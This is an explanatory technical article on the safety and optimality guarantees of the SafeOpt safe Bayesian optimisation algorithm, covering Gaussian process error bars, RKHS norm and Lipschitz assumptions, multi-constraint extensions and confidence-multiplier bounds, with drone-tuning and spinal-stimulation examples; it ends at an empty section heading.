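# What the safety and optimality guarantees of SafeOpt algorithms promise

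## The problem SafeOpt solves and the theorem that comes with it

SafeOpt is an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system by trial and error when a bad enough trial would hurt a patient or break a machine. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm and a theorem about its performance. Under the theorem's assumptions, with high probability, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe trial and, after enough trials, recommends a setting close to the best one it could have reached safely. Many later algorithms extend this theorem or try to make its assumptions easier to meet.

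SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which is used when each measurement is slow or expensive. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the measurements taken so far and uses it to choose the next one. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can handle constraints, but only the final answer has to satisfy them, and a violation during the search wastes at most one trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) stress in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that SafeOpt is meant for cases where a single violation during the search already counts as a failure. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotors, rotational drives, legged robots and a Furuta pendulum (an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm), among other systems, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026).

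### Two gains and a drone

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The controller had two gains, one for how hard the drone corrected an error in position and one for how strongly it damped its own speed. Part of the control software was proprietary, so the team could not work out the best gains from a model and had to test them in flight. In each trial the drone moved one metre and was scored on five seconds of flight. A pair of gains counted as unsafe if it scored significantly worse than the initial pair, with which the drone flew poorly but did not crash.

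Trying gains at random was out of the question, since the search range deliberately included positive gains, which certainly lead to crashes. The algorithm instead stayed close to the known pair at first and moved outwards as the scores came in. After 30 flights it had mapped the score over the safe region, and no flight had fallen below the threshold. (These flights used a simplified version of the algorithm, with a fixed width for the error bars and no Lipschitz constant, so they illustrate the method better than they illustrate the theorem.)

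Sui and colleagues had in mind the treatment of spinal injuries, where electrodes implanted over the spinal cord can help patients recover movement, but a badly chosen stimulation pattern can be painful and set back rehabilitation. They tried SafeOpt on data from 351 stimulations of injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations, with the resulting leg muscle activity as the value to maximise.

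In both cases the problem has the same form. There is a finite set $D$ of inputs and an unknown function $f$ that gives each input $x$ a real value. In round $t$ the algorithm picks an input $x_t$ and receives a noisy measurement

$$y_t = f(x_t) + n_t .$$

SafeOpt searches for an input with as high a value as possible, but every input it tests must satisfy $f(x_t) \ge h$, where $h$ is the safety threshold. The constraint applies to the true value $f(x_t)$. Because measurements are noisy, a safe input can give a reading below $h$, and a reading above $h$ does not prove that the input was safe.

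Since $f$ is unknown, so is the set of safe inputs. The user therefore gives the algorithm a seed set $S_0$ of inputs already known to be safe to start from. In robotics, these often come from a simulation or an engineer's experience, and they can perform badly as long as they are safe.

### The concepts in the theorem

The algorithm needs more than a seed set $S_0$ to explore safely. If the value at one input gave no information about the value at its neighbour, the algorithm could not judge whether its first step outside $S_0$ would be safe. All the assumptions of the theorem limit the risk of taking such a step.

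A **kernel** $k(x,x')$ measures how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-d(x,x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. The lengthscale $\ell$ determines how far apart two inputs can be before knowing the value at one barely helps predict the value at the other. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a rougher kernel from the Matérn family and a lengthscale of 0.05 in each gain. They therefore assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a very different controller.

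**Gaussian process posterior.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel supplies the covariances. After $t$ measurements at $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the process gives every input a posterior mean (the best guess) and a posterior standard deviation (the uncertainty):

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_{1:t},$$

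$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the tested inputs, $k_t(x)$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the tested inputs, $y_{1:t}$ is the list of measurements, and $\sigma^2$ (without a subscript) is the noise variance. The measured values appear in the mean but not in the standard deviation. If the kernel is wrong for the function, surprising measurements will shift the mean, but the standard deviation will be the same as if the measurements had been as expected.

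**Error bars.** SafeOpt puts an interval around the posterior mean at every input:

$$Q_t(x) = \left[\mu_{t-1}(x) - b_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + b_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\right].$$

The confidence multiplier $b_t$ is the number of posterior standard deviations that the confidence interval extends on each side of the posterior mean. Sui and colleagues (2015) and Berkenkamp and colleagues write this multiplier as $\beta_t^{1/2}$, while Fiedler and colleagues write it as $\beta_t$. So "$\beta = 4$" means two standard deviations on each side in the first notation and four in the second.

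**RKHS norm.** The theorem does not treat $f$ as a random draw from the Gaussian process. It treats $f$ as one fixed function, and all the chance comes from the measurement noise. Something therefore has to connect the fixed function to the kernel, and that is the norm of the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS: the space of functions that one can build out of the kernel. For a function that is a finite sum $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, the norm is

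$$\lVert f \rVert_k = \Big(\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A function has a large norm if it is large, or changes quickly, relative to the scales set by the kernel. Suppose that $k(x,x)=1$ everywhere and that two inputs are close enough for the kernel between them to be 0.9. The smallest possible norm is 1.03 for a function with the value 1 at both inputs, and 4.47 for a function with the value 1 at one and −1 at the other. The user has to supply a number $B$ with $\lVert f \rVert_k \le B$. On a finite set of inputs and with a sufficiently rich kernel, as Sui and colleagues remark, every function has a finite norm, so a bound always exists, but the user may not know a value for it.

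**Lipschitz constant.** The function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast the function's value can change between inputs. If the value at $x$ is at least 5 and $L = 2$, then the value at any input one unit away is at least 3, which we know without testing that input.

The noise $n_t$ is **$\sigma$-sub-Gaussian** if, whatever happened in earlier rounds, $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\nu n_t)] \le \exp(\sigma^2\nu^2/2)$ for every real $\nu$. Loosely, large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Zero-mean noise qualifies if it is normal or bounded.

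**Information gain.** How much can a set of measurements reveal about $f$? For measurements at a set $A$ of inputs, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use the mutual information between the measurements and the function under the Gaussian process model, and write $\gamma_t$ for the most that any $t$ measurements could yield:

$$\gamma_t = \max_{|A| = t} \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \sigma^{-2}K_A\right).$$

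With $k(x,x)=1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a single test provides 2.31 nats of information, and repeating it adds only 0.34. Some papers include the factor ½ in the information gain and others do not. The growth rate is the same either way, but constants copied from one paper into another may need adjusting.

### One round of SafeOpt

At the start of round $t$ the algorithm has an error bar for every input and a safe set $S_{t-1}$, the inputs it has already certified. It first narrows the error bars. Each new bar $Q_t(x)$ replaces only as much of the old one as it can tighten:

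$$C_t(x) = C_{t-1}(x) \cap Q_t(x).$$

The process starts from $C_0(x) = [h,\infty)$ for seed inputs, because the user has vouched for their safety, and from the whole real line for all other inputs. The lower and upper ends of $C_t(x)$ are $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$, and its width is $w_t(x)$. Because of the intersection, the lower end never falls and the upper end never rises, so an input that has entered the safe set stays there.

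Then the safe set grows. An input $x'$ joins if some input already in the set has a lower bound high enough for the speed limit to carry its safety across the gap:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\, x' \in D : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\}.$$

The algorithm may only test inputs in $S_t$, but it does not test all of them. It keeps two kinds of candidate. A *potential maximiser* is an input that might still be the best in the safe set, because its upper bound is at least as high as everyone's lower bound:

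$$M_t = \{\, x \in S_t : u_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \ell_t(x') \,\}.$$

An *expander* is an input that might enlarge the safe set. If its true value turned out to be as high as its upper bound, at least one new input would qualify:

$$G_t = \{\, x \in S_t : u_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in D\setminus S_t \,\}.$$

SafeOpt tests whichever of these candidates has the widest error bar, $x_t = \arg\max_{x \in G_t \cup M_t} w_t(x)$, adds the measurement to the data, and repeats the process.

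A small example with made-up numbers shows the sets at work. Ten inputs, numbered 0 to 9, lie one unit apart on a line. The threshold is $h = 0$, the Lipschitz constant is $L = 1$, and the only seed is input 0. The kernel is squared exponential with lengthscale 2, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the multiplier stays at 3. The first test, at input 0, returns 2.33. The second round then begins like this:

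| Input | Error bar | Width | Certified safe | Expander | Potential maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 to 2.61 | 0.60 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.60 to 3.00 | 2.40 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | −0.99 to 3.00 | 3.99 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | −2.09 to 3.00 | 5.09 | no | – | – |

Input 2 is in the safe set although its own error bar dips below zero. The Lipschitz constant vouches for it: the value at input 0 is at least 2.01 and can fall by at most 2 over two units. Input 3 is one unit too far away, so the algorithm may not touch it, even though it is more uncertain than any of the certified inputs. Input 0 is no expander, because even at its most optimistic value of 2.61 it could not vouch for anything three units off. (The upper ends at 3.00 come from the intersection. The first round's bars ran from −3 to 3, and the new ones would have gone higher.)

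So the second test goes to input 2. If it returns 1.50, the error bar there shrinks to between 1.20 and 1.80. The lower end is then high enough to certify input 3, one unit away, as safe. The result also rules out input 2 as the best input, because the upper end of its error bar is now below the lower bound at input 0. If the test had returned 1.20 instead, the lower end would have been about 0.91, and the safe set would not have grown.

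If the user stops the algorithm after round $t$, it recommends the certified input with the highest lower bound,

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \ell_t(x),$$

which in the example is still input 0. The recommended input and the tested input are usually different. A test goes where the algorithm knows least among the candidates, and the recommendation goes to the input whose value it can best vouch for.

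Testing expanders helps SafeOpt reach better regions. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which certifies inputs in the same way but always tests the certified input with the highest upper bound. They ran both on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, with 100 safe starting points for each function and 100 tests per run. Both rarely tested anything below the threshold. But Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum, because the way to better regions led through inputs just above the threshold, and its selection rule favors higher values. SafeOpt tested those inputs as expanders and ended closer to the best reachable value on average.

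### The theorem of 2015

The original theorem covers the algorithm as just described. Its assumptions are these:

- $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and RKHS norm at most $B$.
- The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its size never exceeds $\sigma$.
- The seed set is not empty, and $f(x) \ge h$ at every input in it.
- The multiplier $b_t$ follows a formula in $B$, $\gamma_t$ and $\delta$ that makes the error bars wide enough to contain $f$ at every input and in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

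Let $t^*$ be the smallest positive integer that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{b_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C_1\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

Then, for any accuracy $\epsilon > 0$ and any failure probability $\delta$ between 0 and 1, both of the following hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

1. **Safety:** $f(x_t) \ge h$ for all $t \ge 1$.
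2. **Optimality:** $f(\hat{x}_t) \ge f^*_\epsilon - \epsilon$ for all $t \ge t^*$.

The benchmark $f^*_\epsilon$ is the highest value of $f$ in the $\epsilon$-reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. This set contains the inputs that one could certify as safe from the seed set by repeated Lipschitz steps if one knew $f$ to within $\epsilon$ on the inputs already certified. The benchmark can be well below the highest value of $f$ on all of $D$. The set $\bar R_0(S_0)$ in the formula for $t^*$ is defined the same way, but with $f$ known exactly, and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of inputs in it.

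The probability $1-\delta$ applies to the whole run, not to each test, and it covers safety and optimality together. Both guarantees follow from the *coverage event*, in which the error bars contain the true function at every point and in every round. When that event occurs, the algorithm is safe in every round, however many there are. The theorem guarantees neither safety nor optimality if the coverage event fails.

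Sui and colleagues introduce the seed set as one that contains at least one safe input, but the theorem requires every input in it to be safe, because the algorithm may test any of them. Their $B$ bounds the square of the norm, so it corresponds to $B^2$ in the statement above. They derive the posterior formulas from normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, but the theorem assumes bounded noise. The algorithm uses the Gaussian process to compute error bars, and the theorem applies to whatever noise the real system produces, as long as it stays within the bound.

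SafeOpt does not take the accuracy $\epsilon$ as an input, so it makes the same tests whatever $\epsilon$ the user has in mind. The theorem holds for all values of $\epsilon$ at once, with a later $t^*$ for a smaller $\epsilon$. A user who wants a given accuracy can stop once no candidate in $G_t \cup M_t$ has an error bar wider than $\epsilon$, because the recommendation then meets the optimality condition with high probability.

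### Several separate constraints

In the 2015 version, the function to be maximised is also the one that must not fall too low. Berkenkamp and colleagues found on their drone that this can be unsuitable. They scored a second controller, whose parameters were a time constant and a damping ratio, by tracking error alone. By that score, increasingly aggressive flying appeared acceptable, and the region classified as safe included time constants as low as 0.3. But aggressive settings also amplify sensor noise. The drone had a serious crash, and the team broke off the experiment. Tracking error did not reveal the danger beforehand, because the score stays good until the drone crashes and then drops abruptly. A function with such a drop does not satisfy the smoothness assumptions.

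They remedied this by also requiring the drone's angular velocity, which does give warning, to stay below 0.5 radians per second. With this second constraint, the algorithm explored larger damping ratios instead of ever smaller time constants, and it stopped before violating the limit.

The general algorithm is called SafeOpt-MC, for multiple constraints. It maximises a performance function $f$ while $q$ further functions $g_1,\dots,g_q$ must all stay at or above zero. (Any other threshold can be moved to zero by subtracting a constant.) Each test returns $q+1$ noisy measurements, one for the performance and one for each constraint. A round runs much as before:

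- An input joins the safe set only if every constraint vouches for it by a Lipschitz step. Different constraints may do so from different certified inputs.
- Potential maximisers depend on the error bars of $f$ alone.
- An expander is a certified input at which at least one constraint, at its upper bound, would vouch for an input outside the safe set.
- The algorithm tests the candidate with the widest error bar for any of the $q+1$ functions.

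(The printed pseudocode defines an expander as an input that could add zero or more new inputs, which would make every certified input an expander. The definition in the text of the paper, more than zero, is the one to implement.)

The theorem carries over almost word for word. Suppose that the $q+1$ functions, taken together as one function of the input and an index, have RKHS norm at most $B$, that the constraints have Lipschitz constant $L$, that the noise is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, and that every seed satisfies every constraint. Choose $b_n$ so that the error bars cover all the functions, and let $n^*$ be the smallest positive integer with

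$$\frac{n^*}{b_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{(q+1)n^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C_1\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\right)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Then, with joint probability at least $1-\delta$, every tested input satisfies all the constraints ($g_i(x_n) \ge 0$ for all $i$ and all $n \ge 1$), and the recommended input satisfies $f(\hat{x}_n) \ge f^*_\epsilon - \epsilon$ for all $n \ge n^*$. The reachable set used to define $f^*_\epsilon$ now depends on the constraints, and the performance function only ranks the inputs inside that set.

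This version allows sub-Gaussian noise, which includes normal noise, a standard case that the 2015 statement leaves out. The information gain has the index $(q+1)n^*$ because each test yields $q+1$ measurements. The norm bound is more demanding because a single $B$ must bound the joint norm of all the functions. If the kernel treats the functions as unrelated, the square of the joint norm is the sum of the squares of the individual norms.

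### What the user has to supply

Besides the set of inputs and the threshold, which define the problem, a user of SafeOpt has to supply six things. The safety and optimality halves of the theorem use them differently.

| Input | What the user vouches for | Use in the safety half | Use in the optimality half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel $k$ | $f$ belongs to the kernel's function space | shape of the error bars | shape of the error bars; growth of $\gamma_t$ |
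| Norm bound $B$ | the RKHS norm of $f$ is at most $B$ | width of the error bars | width of the error bars, and so the number of tests |
| Noise level $\sigma$ | the noise is no worse than this | width of the error bars | width of the error bars; $\gamma_t$ and $C_1$ |
| Lipschitz constant $L$ | $f$ never changes faster than this | must be true of $f$ | only sets the length of a step |
| Seed set $S_0$ | every input in it is safe | the first tests; all later certificates start here | where the reachable set starts |
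| Failure probability $\delta$ | nothing; it is a choice | probability of the coverage event | the same event |

The constant $C_1$ depends on a convention from Srinivas and colleagues, who scale the kernel so that $k(x,x) \le 1$. A user with a differently scaled kernel has to rescale before calculating the number of tests.

The row for $L$ differs from the others because, in the proof by Berkenkamp and colleagues, only the safety guarantee needs $L$ to be a true bound on how fast $f$ can change. The optimality argument uses the same $L$ in the algorithm and in the definition of the reachable set, and it holds whether or not $f$ obeys that bound. Setting $L$ too high keeps the algorithm safe but shortens its steps and shrinks the reachable set. If $L$ is too low, the optimality guarantee still holds relative to the reachable set, but that set may now contain unsafe inputs, and the algorithm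 may test them. Some variants don't need a separate $L$. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), for instance, describes an algorithm that derives the continuity of $f$ from the norm bound $B$, so the user has one fewer number to find but relies more heavily on $B$.

An error in $B$ does more damage than an error in $L$. If $B$ is too small, the multiplier is too small and the error bars may fail to contain $f$, so the theorem no longer supports either the safety or the optimality guarantee. If $B$ is far too large, both guarantees still hold, but the error bars may be so wide that the algorithm cannot certify anything beyond the seeds. Fiedler and colleagues call the known norm bound the most delicate of the assumptions. An engineer often has some idea of how fast a drone's performance changes with a gain, or how noisy a sensor is, but rarely has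 any idea of the RKHS norm of an unknown function.

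## How error bars can cover the function at every input and in every round

Both guarantees in the theorem depend on the coverage event, so the user needs multipliers $b_t$ for which

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\,|f(x)-\mu_{t-1}(x)| \le b_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in D \text{ and all } t\ge 1\Big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

If this event occurs and the seeds really are safe, $f$ also lies inside the narrower, intersected intervals $C_t(x)$.

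A normal variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and within three 99.7% of the time. These figures apply to one input in one round, and only if $f$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process, so they don't guarantee that error bars of two or three standard deviations cover $f$ at every input and in every round.

### Many inputs and many rounds

Suppose the Gaussian process model is exactly right and $D$ contains 1,000 inputs, far enough apart for the function's values at them to be nearly independent. An error bar of three standard deviations misses the function at a given input with probability 0.27%. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 error bars misses is about 93%. This probability is lower if the values at neighbouring inputs are correlated, but it is usually still far above 0.27%.

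SafeOpt also recomputes the error bars after every test and never removes an input from the safe set. If the lower end of a bar is above the function's true value in even one round, an unsafe input can enter the set and stay there.

Srinivas and colleagues handle inputs and rounds together by adding up the probabilities of a miss. A normal variable lands more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. If round $t$ gets a share $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the total failure probability, the shares of all rounds add up to $\delta$. Dividing each share among the $|D|$ inputs gives

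$$b_t = \sqrt{2\ln\!\big(|D|\,\pi^2t^2/(6\delta)\big)} .$$

With 1,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier in round 100 is 6.5. It grows very slowly after that because the number of inputs and the number of rounds appear only inside a logarithm.

### One fixed function, and inputs that depend on the noise

That formula applies to the Bayesian reading of the bound, in which the probability covers both the random draw of $f$ and the noise. In this reading, choosing inputs based on earlier measurements doesn't affect the bound, because the posterior already accounts for all the measurements and the choice of inputs adds no further information about $f$.

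The SafeOpt theorem is frequentist, meaning that $f$ is fixed and only the noise is random. An engineer has one drone with one score function, and a guarantee that averages over functions drawn from a prior can fail for that drone every time. Suppose that $f(x)=5$ at an input where the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before the first test, an error bar of three standard deviations runs from −3 to 3, so it misses $f(x)$ in every run. Such a value is extremely rare under the prior, but that does not help an engineer whose function has it. The frequentist guarantee holds for every function that satisfies the norm bound, and Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that this includes a function chosen by an adversary.

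The frequentist guarantee does not cover the Bayesian case, however. Srinivas and colleagues note that, with the usual kernels on a continuous domain, a random draw from the Gaussian process almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, so no finite $B$ bounds it. On a finite set $D$, the norm is finite but can be large. If the kernel matrix over $D$ is invertible, the squared norm of a draw averages $|D|$, so a typical draw over 1,000 inputs has a norm of about 32.

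In the frequentist interpretation, the way the algorithm chooses its inputs does matter. If noise makes the first measurement at an input too low, the input may drop out of the potential maximisers. If it is not an expander either, SafeOpt does not test it again, and the error stays in the data. If noise makes the first measurement too high, the input remains a candidate, and further tests correct the error. The errors left in the data are therefore not a fair sample of the noise, and a bound that assumes inputs chosen in advance does not apply.

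### What the multiplier has to pay for

The later proofs split the error of the posterior mean into two parts. From here on, $\sigma$ is the level of the real noise and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the user enters into the posterior formulas, which the original SafeOpt sets to $\sigma^2$. The two need not agree. With $f_{1:t}$ for the true values at the tested inputs and $n_{1:t}$ for the noise,

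$$\mu_t(x)-f(x) = \underbrace{k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}f_{1:t}-f(x)}_{\text{error without noise}} \;+\; \underbrace{k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}n_{1:t}}_{\text{error from noise}} .$$

The first part of the error would remain even with perfect measurements, because finitely many tests do not determine $f$ and the model shrinks its estimates towards zero. It is never larger than $\lVert f\rVert_k\,\sigma_t(x)$, whatever inputs the algorithm chose, which is why $B$ appears in the multiplier. In the example with $f(x)=5$, the norm is at least 5, so a correct $B$ makes the first error bar wide enough.

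The noise is the harder part, and most of the progress since 2010 has been in bounding it more tightly.

### The multiplier in the original SafeOpt

Sui and colleagues took their multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues. In their notation it is

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta), \qquad b_t = \beta_t^{1/2},$$

where $B$ bounds the squared norm. With $B$ as a bound on the norm itself, as elsewhere here, the first term is $2B^2$. The formula requires noise that never exceeds $\sigma$ in size.

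The proof tracks the squared distance between $\mu_t$ and $f$, in a norm that gives extra weight to the inputs already tested. Each new measurement changes this distance by a random amount with mean zero, plus a smaller amount that the information gain controls. Freedman's concentration inequality then bounds the sum of the random changes. The inequality requires each change to be small, which holds if the error bars were valid in all earlier rounds, so the proof proceeds by induction over the rounds.

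Suppose $\gamma=10$, $t=100$, $\delta=0.01$, $B=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Then $\ln(t/\delta)$ is 9.21, its cube is 781, and the multiplier is about 1,500. A norm bound of 1 already implies that $f$ lies between −1 and 1 everywhere (with the kernel scaled so that $k(x,x)=1$). Getting an error bar of ±0.1 with this multiplier would require testing the same input about 2.3 million times.

Part of this width comes from rounding up in the proof. The last step only requires $b_t^2$ to be at least $144\gamma\ln(t^2/\delta)$ and at least $\big(\tfrac{8}{3}\ln(t^2/\delta)\big)^2$. Using the smallest such $b_t$ would reduce the multiplier in the example to about 140, which is still far too large for an experiment on a robot. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the 2010 bound "quite loose".

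### Betting against the noise

*On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) replaced the round-by-round induction with a single argument that covers all rounds. The argument can be pictured as following a gambler who bets on patterns in the noise.

Take any function $g$ and define

$$M_t(g) = \exp\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t}\Big[\frac{g(x_s)\,n_s}{\sigma}-\frac{g(x_s)^2}{2}\Big]\Big).$$

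This is the wealth, after $t$ rounds, of a gambler who started with 1 and bet that the noise would follow the pattern $g$. The algorithm fixes each $x_s$ before the noise $n_s$ arrives, so the sub-Gaussian assumption implies that the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average, no matter how the algorithm used the earlier noise to pick $x_s$. Such a process is called a supermartingale.

Nobody knows in advance which pattern the noise will happen to follow, so the gambler spreads the initial stake over all patterns, weighted as if $g$ were a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $k/\lambda$. The total wealth has a closed form:

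$$M_t = \det(I+K_t/\lambda)^{-1/2}\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,n_{1:t}^\top K_t(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}n_{1:t}\Big).$$

It still cannot grow on average, so the probability that it *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, we get with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$ together,

$$n_{1:t}^\top K_t(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}n_{1:t} \;\le\; \sigma^2\big[\ln\det(I+K_t/\lambda)+2\ln(1/\delta)\big].$$

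By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error from noise at any input $x$ is at most $\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt\lambda$ times the square root of the left-hand side. This holds for every $x$ at once, so the bound does not depend on the number of inputs, and $D$ can be infinite. The argument also does not divide $\delta$ among the rounds, which is why the factor $\ln^3(t/\delta)$ disappears.

The inequality is "self-normalised" because the tested inputs themselves determine the scale on which it measures the noise. The determinant appears because the proof averages over many patterns that the noise could resemble. It grows as the inputs become more varied, since the noise can then resemble more patterns. Half its logarithm is the information gain of the tests, which is at most $\gamma_t$.

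In the form that Chowdhury and Gopalan published, the multiplier is

$$b_t = B+\sigma\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

With the numbers above, this gives about 1.6. It is tempting to conclude that the error bars shrank by a factor of a thousand, but the two multipliers apply to different standard deviations. The 2017 theorem sets $\lambda=1+2/T$, where $T$ is the planned number of rounds, while the 2010 theorem sets $\lambda=\sigma^2$, or 0.01 here. A larger $\lambda$ tells the model that the measurements are noisier, so the posterior standard deviation falls more slowly. (The small excess over 1 is there because repeated tests of the same input make $K_t$ singular, and the 1 under the square root pays for it.)

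If we keep $\lambda=0.01$ and $\gamma=10$, the self-normalised argument gives a multiplier of about 6.4. That is the fair comparison with 1,500.

SafeOpt-MC, the version for several constraints, inherited a problem from this difference. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

$$b_n = B+4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{(n-1)(q+1)}+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$$

and base it on the 2017 theorem, but their posterior formulas set $\lambda=\sigma^2$. When $\lambda=\sigma^2$, the error from noise at an often-tested input is typically about one posterior standard deviation, however small $\sigma$ is. The noise term in their multiplier, by contrast, vanishes as $\sigma$ goes to zero. With a kernel scaled to 1, the self-normalised bound supports their formula if $\sigma$ is at least about 0.35. For less noisy systems, a user should switch to the form with the determinant.

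### Computing the width from the tests actually made

The maximum information gain $\gamma_t$ is difficult to use in practice. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, and upper bounds on it are often only growth rates with unspecified constants, which do not give a number to put into an algorithm.

But when SafeOpt computes its error bars, it already knows which inputs it has tested. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore stop the 2017 proof one step early and keep the determinant. A very similar bound was already available in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, several years before the 2017 paper. In a form that works for any $\lambda>0$, it reads

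$$b_t = B+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K_{t-1}/\lambda\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) remarks that central papers on the subject never cited the thesis result, and that other researchers later rediscovered weaker versions of it. For $\lambda\le1$ the 2021 and thesis bounds agree, and Fiedler and colleagues consider the difference negligible in practice for larger values too. (Two misprints can trip up an implementer. The 2021 theorem omits the factor $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which makes the bars too narrow when $\lambda<1$. The 2024 paper restores it but leaves out a square root on the determinant in the thesis version, which makes the bars wider than necessary.)

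If SafeOpt has made 100 tests, all at the same input, the log-determinant is 9.2, compared with the 20 that $\gamma=10$ allows for, and the multiplier is 5.3 instead of 6.4. A user can compute the log-determinant at every round from quantities that the posterior formulas need anyway. But it can't be used to predict how wide the bars will become, so the bound on the number of tests still has to use $\gamma_t$.

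The table compares the formulas at $\gamma=10$. The last column shows how many times a single input must be tested for its error bar to shrink to ±0.1, with the multiplier held fixed. This number accounts for the different values of $\lambda$, so it is a better basis for comparing the formulas than the multiplier alone.

| Bound | Noise | Model noise variance $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Tests for ±0.1 |
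|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, used in SafeOpt | bounded | 0.01 | 1,531 | 2.3 million |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | sub-Gaussian | just above 1 | 1.56 | 242 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, used in SafeOpt-MC | sub-Gaussian | 0.01 | 2.58 | 7, but without a valid proof at this noise level |
| Abbasi-Yadkori, with $\gamma$ in place of the determinant | sub-Gaussian | 0.01 | 6.40 | 41 |

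(Holding $\gamma$ at 10 is slightly unfair to the 2017 bound, since a larger $\lambda$ means less information gain. But even with $\gamma=0$ it would need about 180 tests.)

In the 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues tested the newer error bars on 50 functions with known norms, generating 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements for each function. With a squared exponential kernel, the multipliers averaged 4.2 for $\delta=0.1$ and 4.9 for $\delta=0.0001$. They were slightly larger with a Matérn kernel. The error bars contained the whole function in every repetition, even at $\delta=0.1$, where the theorem allows a tenth of them to fail. So the bound is somewhat loose, at least for functions like these. We can't tell from this experiment how loose it would be in SafeOpt, because the inputs were random and did not depend on the noise. The multipliers also come from the formula without $1/\sqrt\lambda$.

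### If the kernel is wrong

The proofs for all the frequentist multipliers assume that $B$ bounds the norm of $f$ under the kernel the user chose. None of these proofs covers repeatedly refitting the lengthscale to the data during the run.

Overestimating the lengthscale is the more dangerous mistake, since it makes the model expect a smoother function than the real one. When Fiedler and colleagues used a model with lengthscale 0.5 on functions with lengthscale 0.2, the error bars failed more often than $\delta$ allows for 2 of the 50 functions at $\delta=0.1$, and for 13 of the 50 at $\delta=0.0001$. They found these failures with only one way of generating test functions. When they built the functions as random sums of kernels, the usual method, the error bars did not fail more often than $\delta$ allows for any function. Error bars may therefore hold in a simulation only because the test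 functions were too easy.

Their paper also says that underestimating the lengthscale of a squared exponential kernel leaves the guarantee unchanged. The function does stay in the kernel's function space, but its norm can grow beyond the bound $B$. In one dimension, a single squared exponential bump with lengthscale 0.5 has norm 1 under its own kernel and about 1.36 under a kernel with lengthscale 0.2. A user who shortens the lengthscale to be cautious may therefore have to raise $B$ as well.

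They also prove a bound that tolerates a limited error in the kernel. In the experiment, its error bars covered every function but were about 95 wide on average. The example function in the paper has norm 2, so its values must lie between −2 and 2, and bars that wide would never certify anything that the norm bound alone does not.

### Can the information gain be removed?

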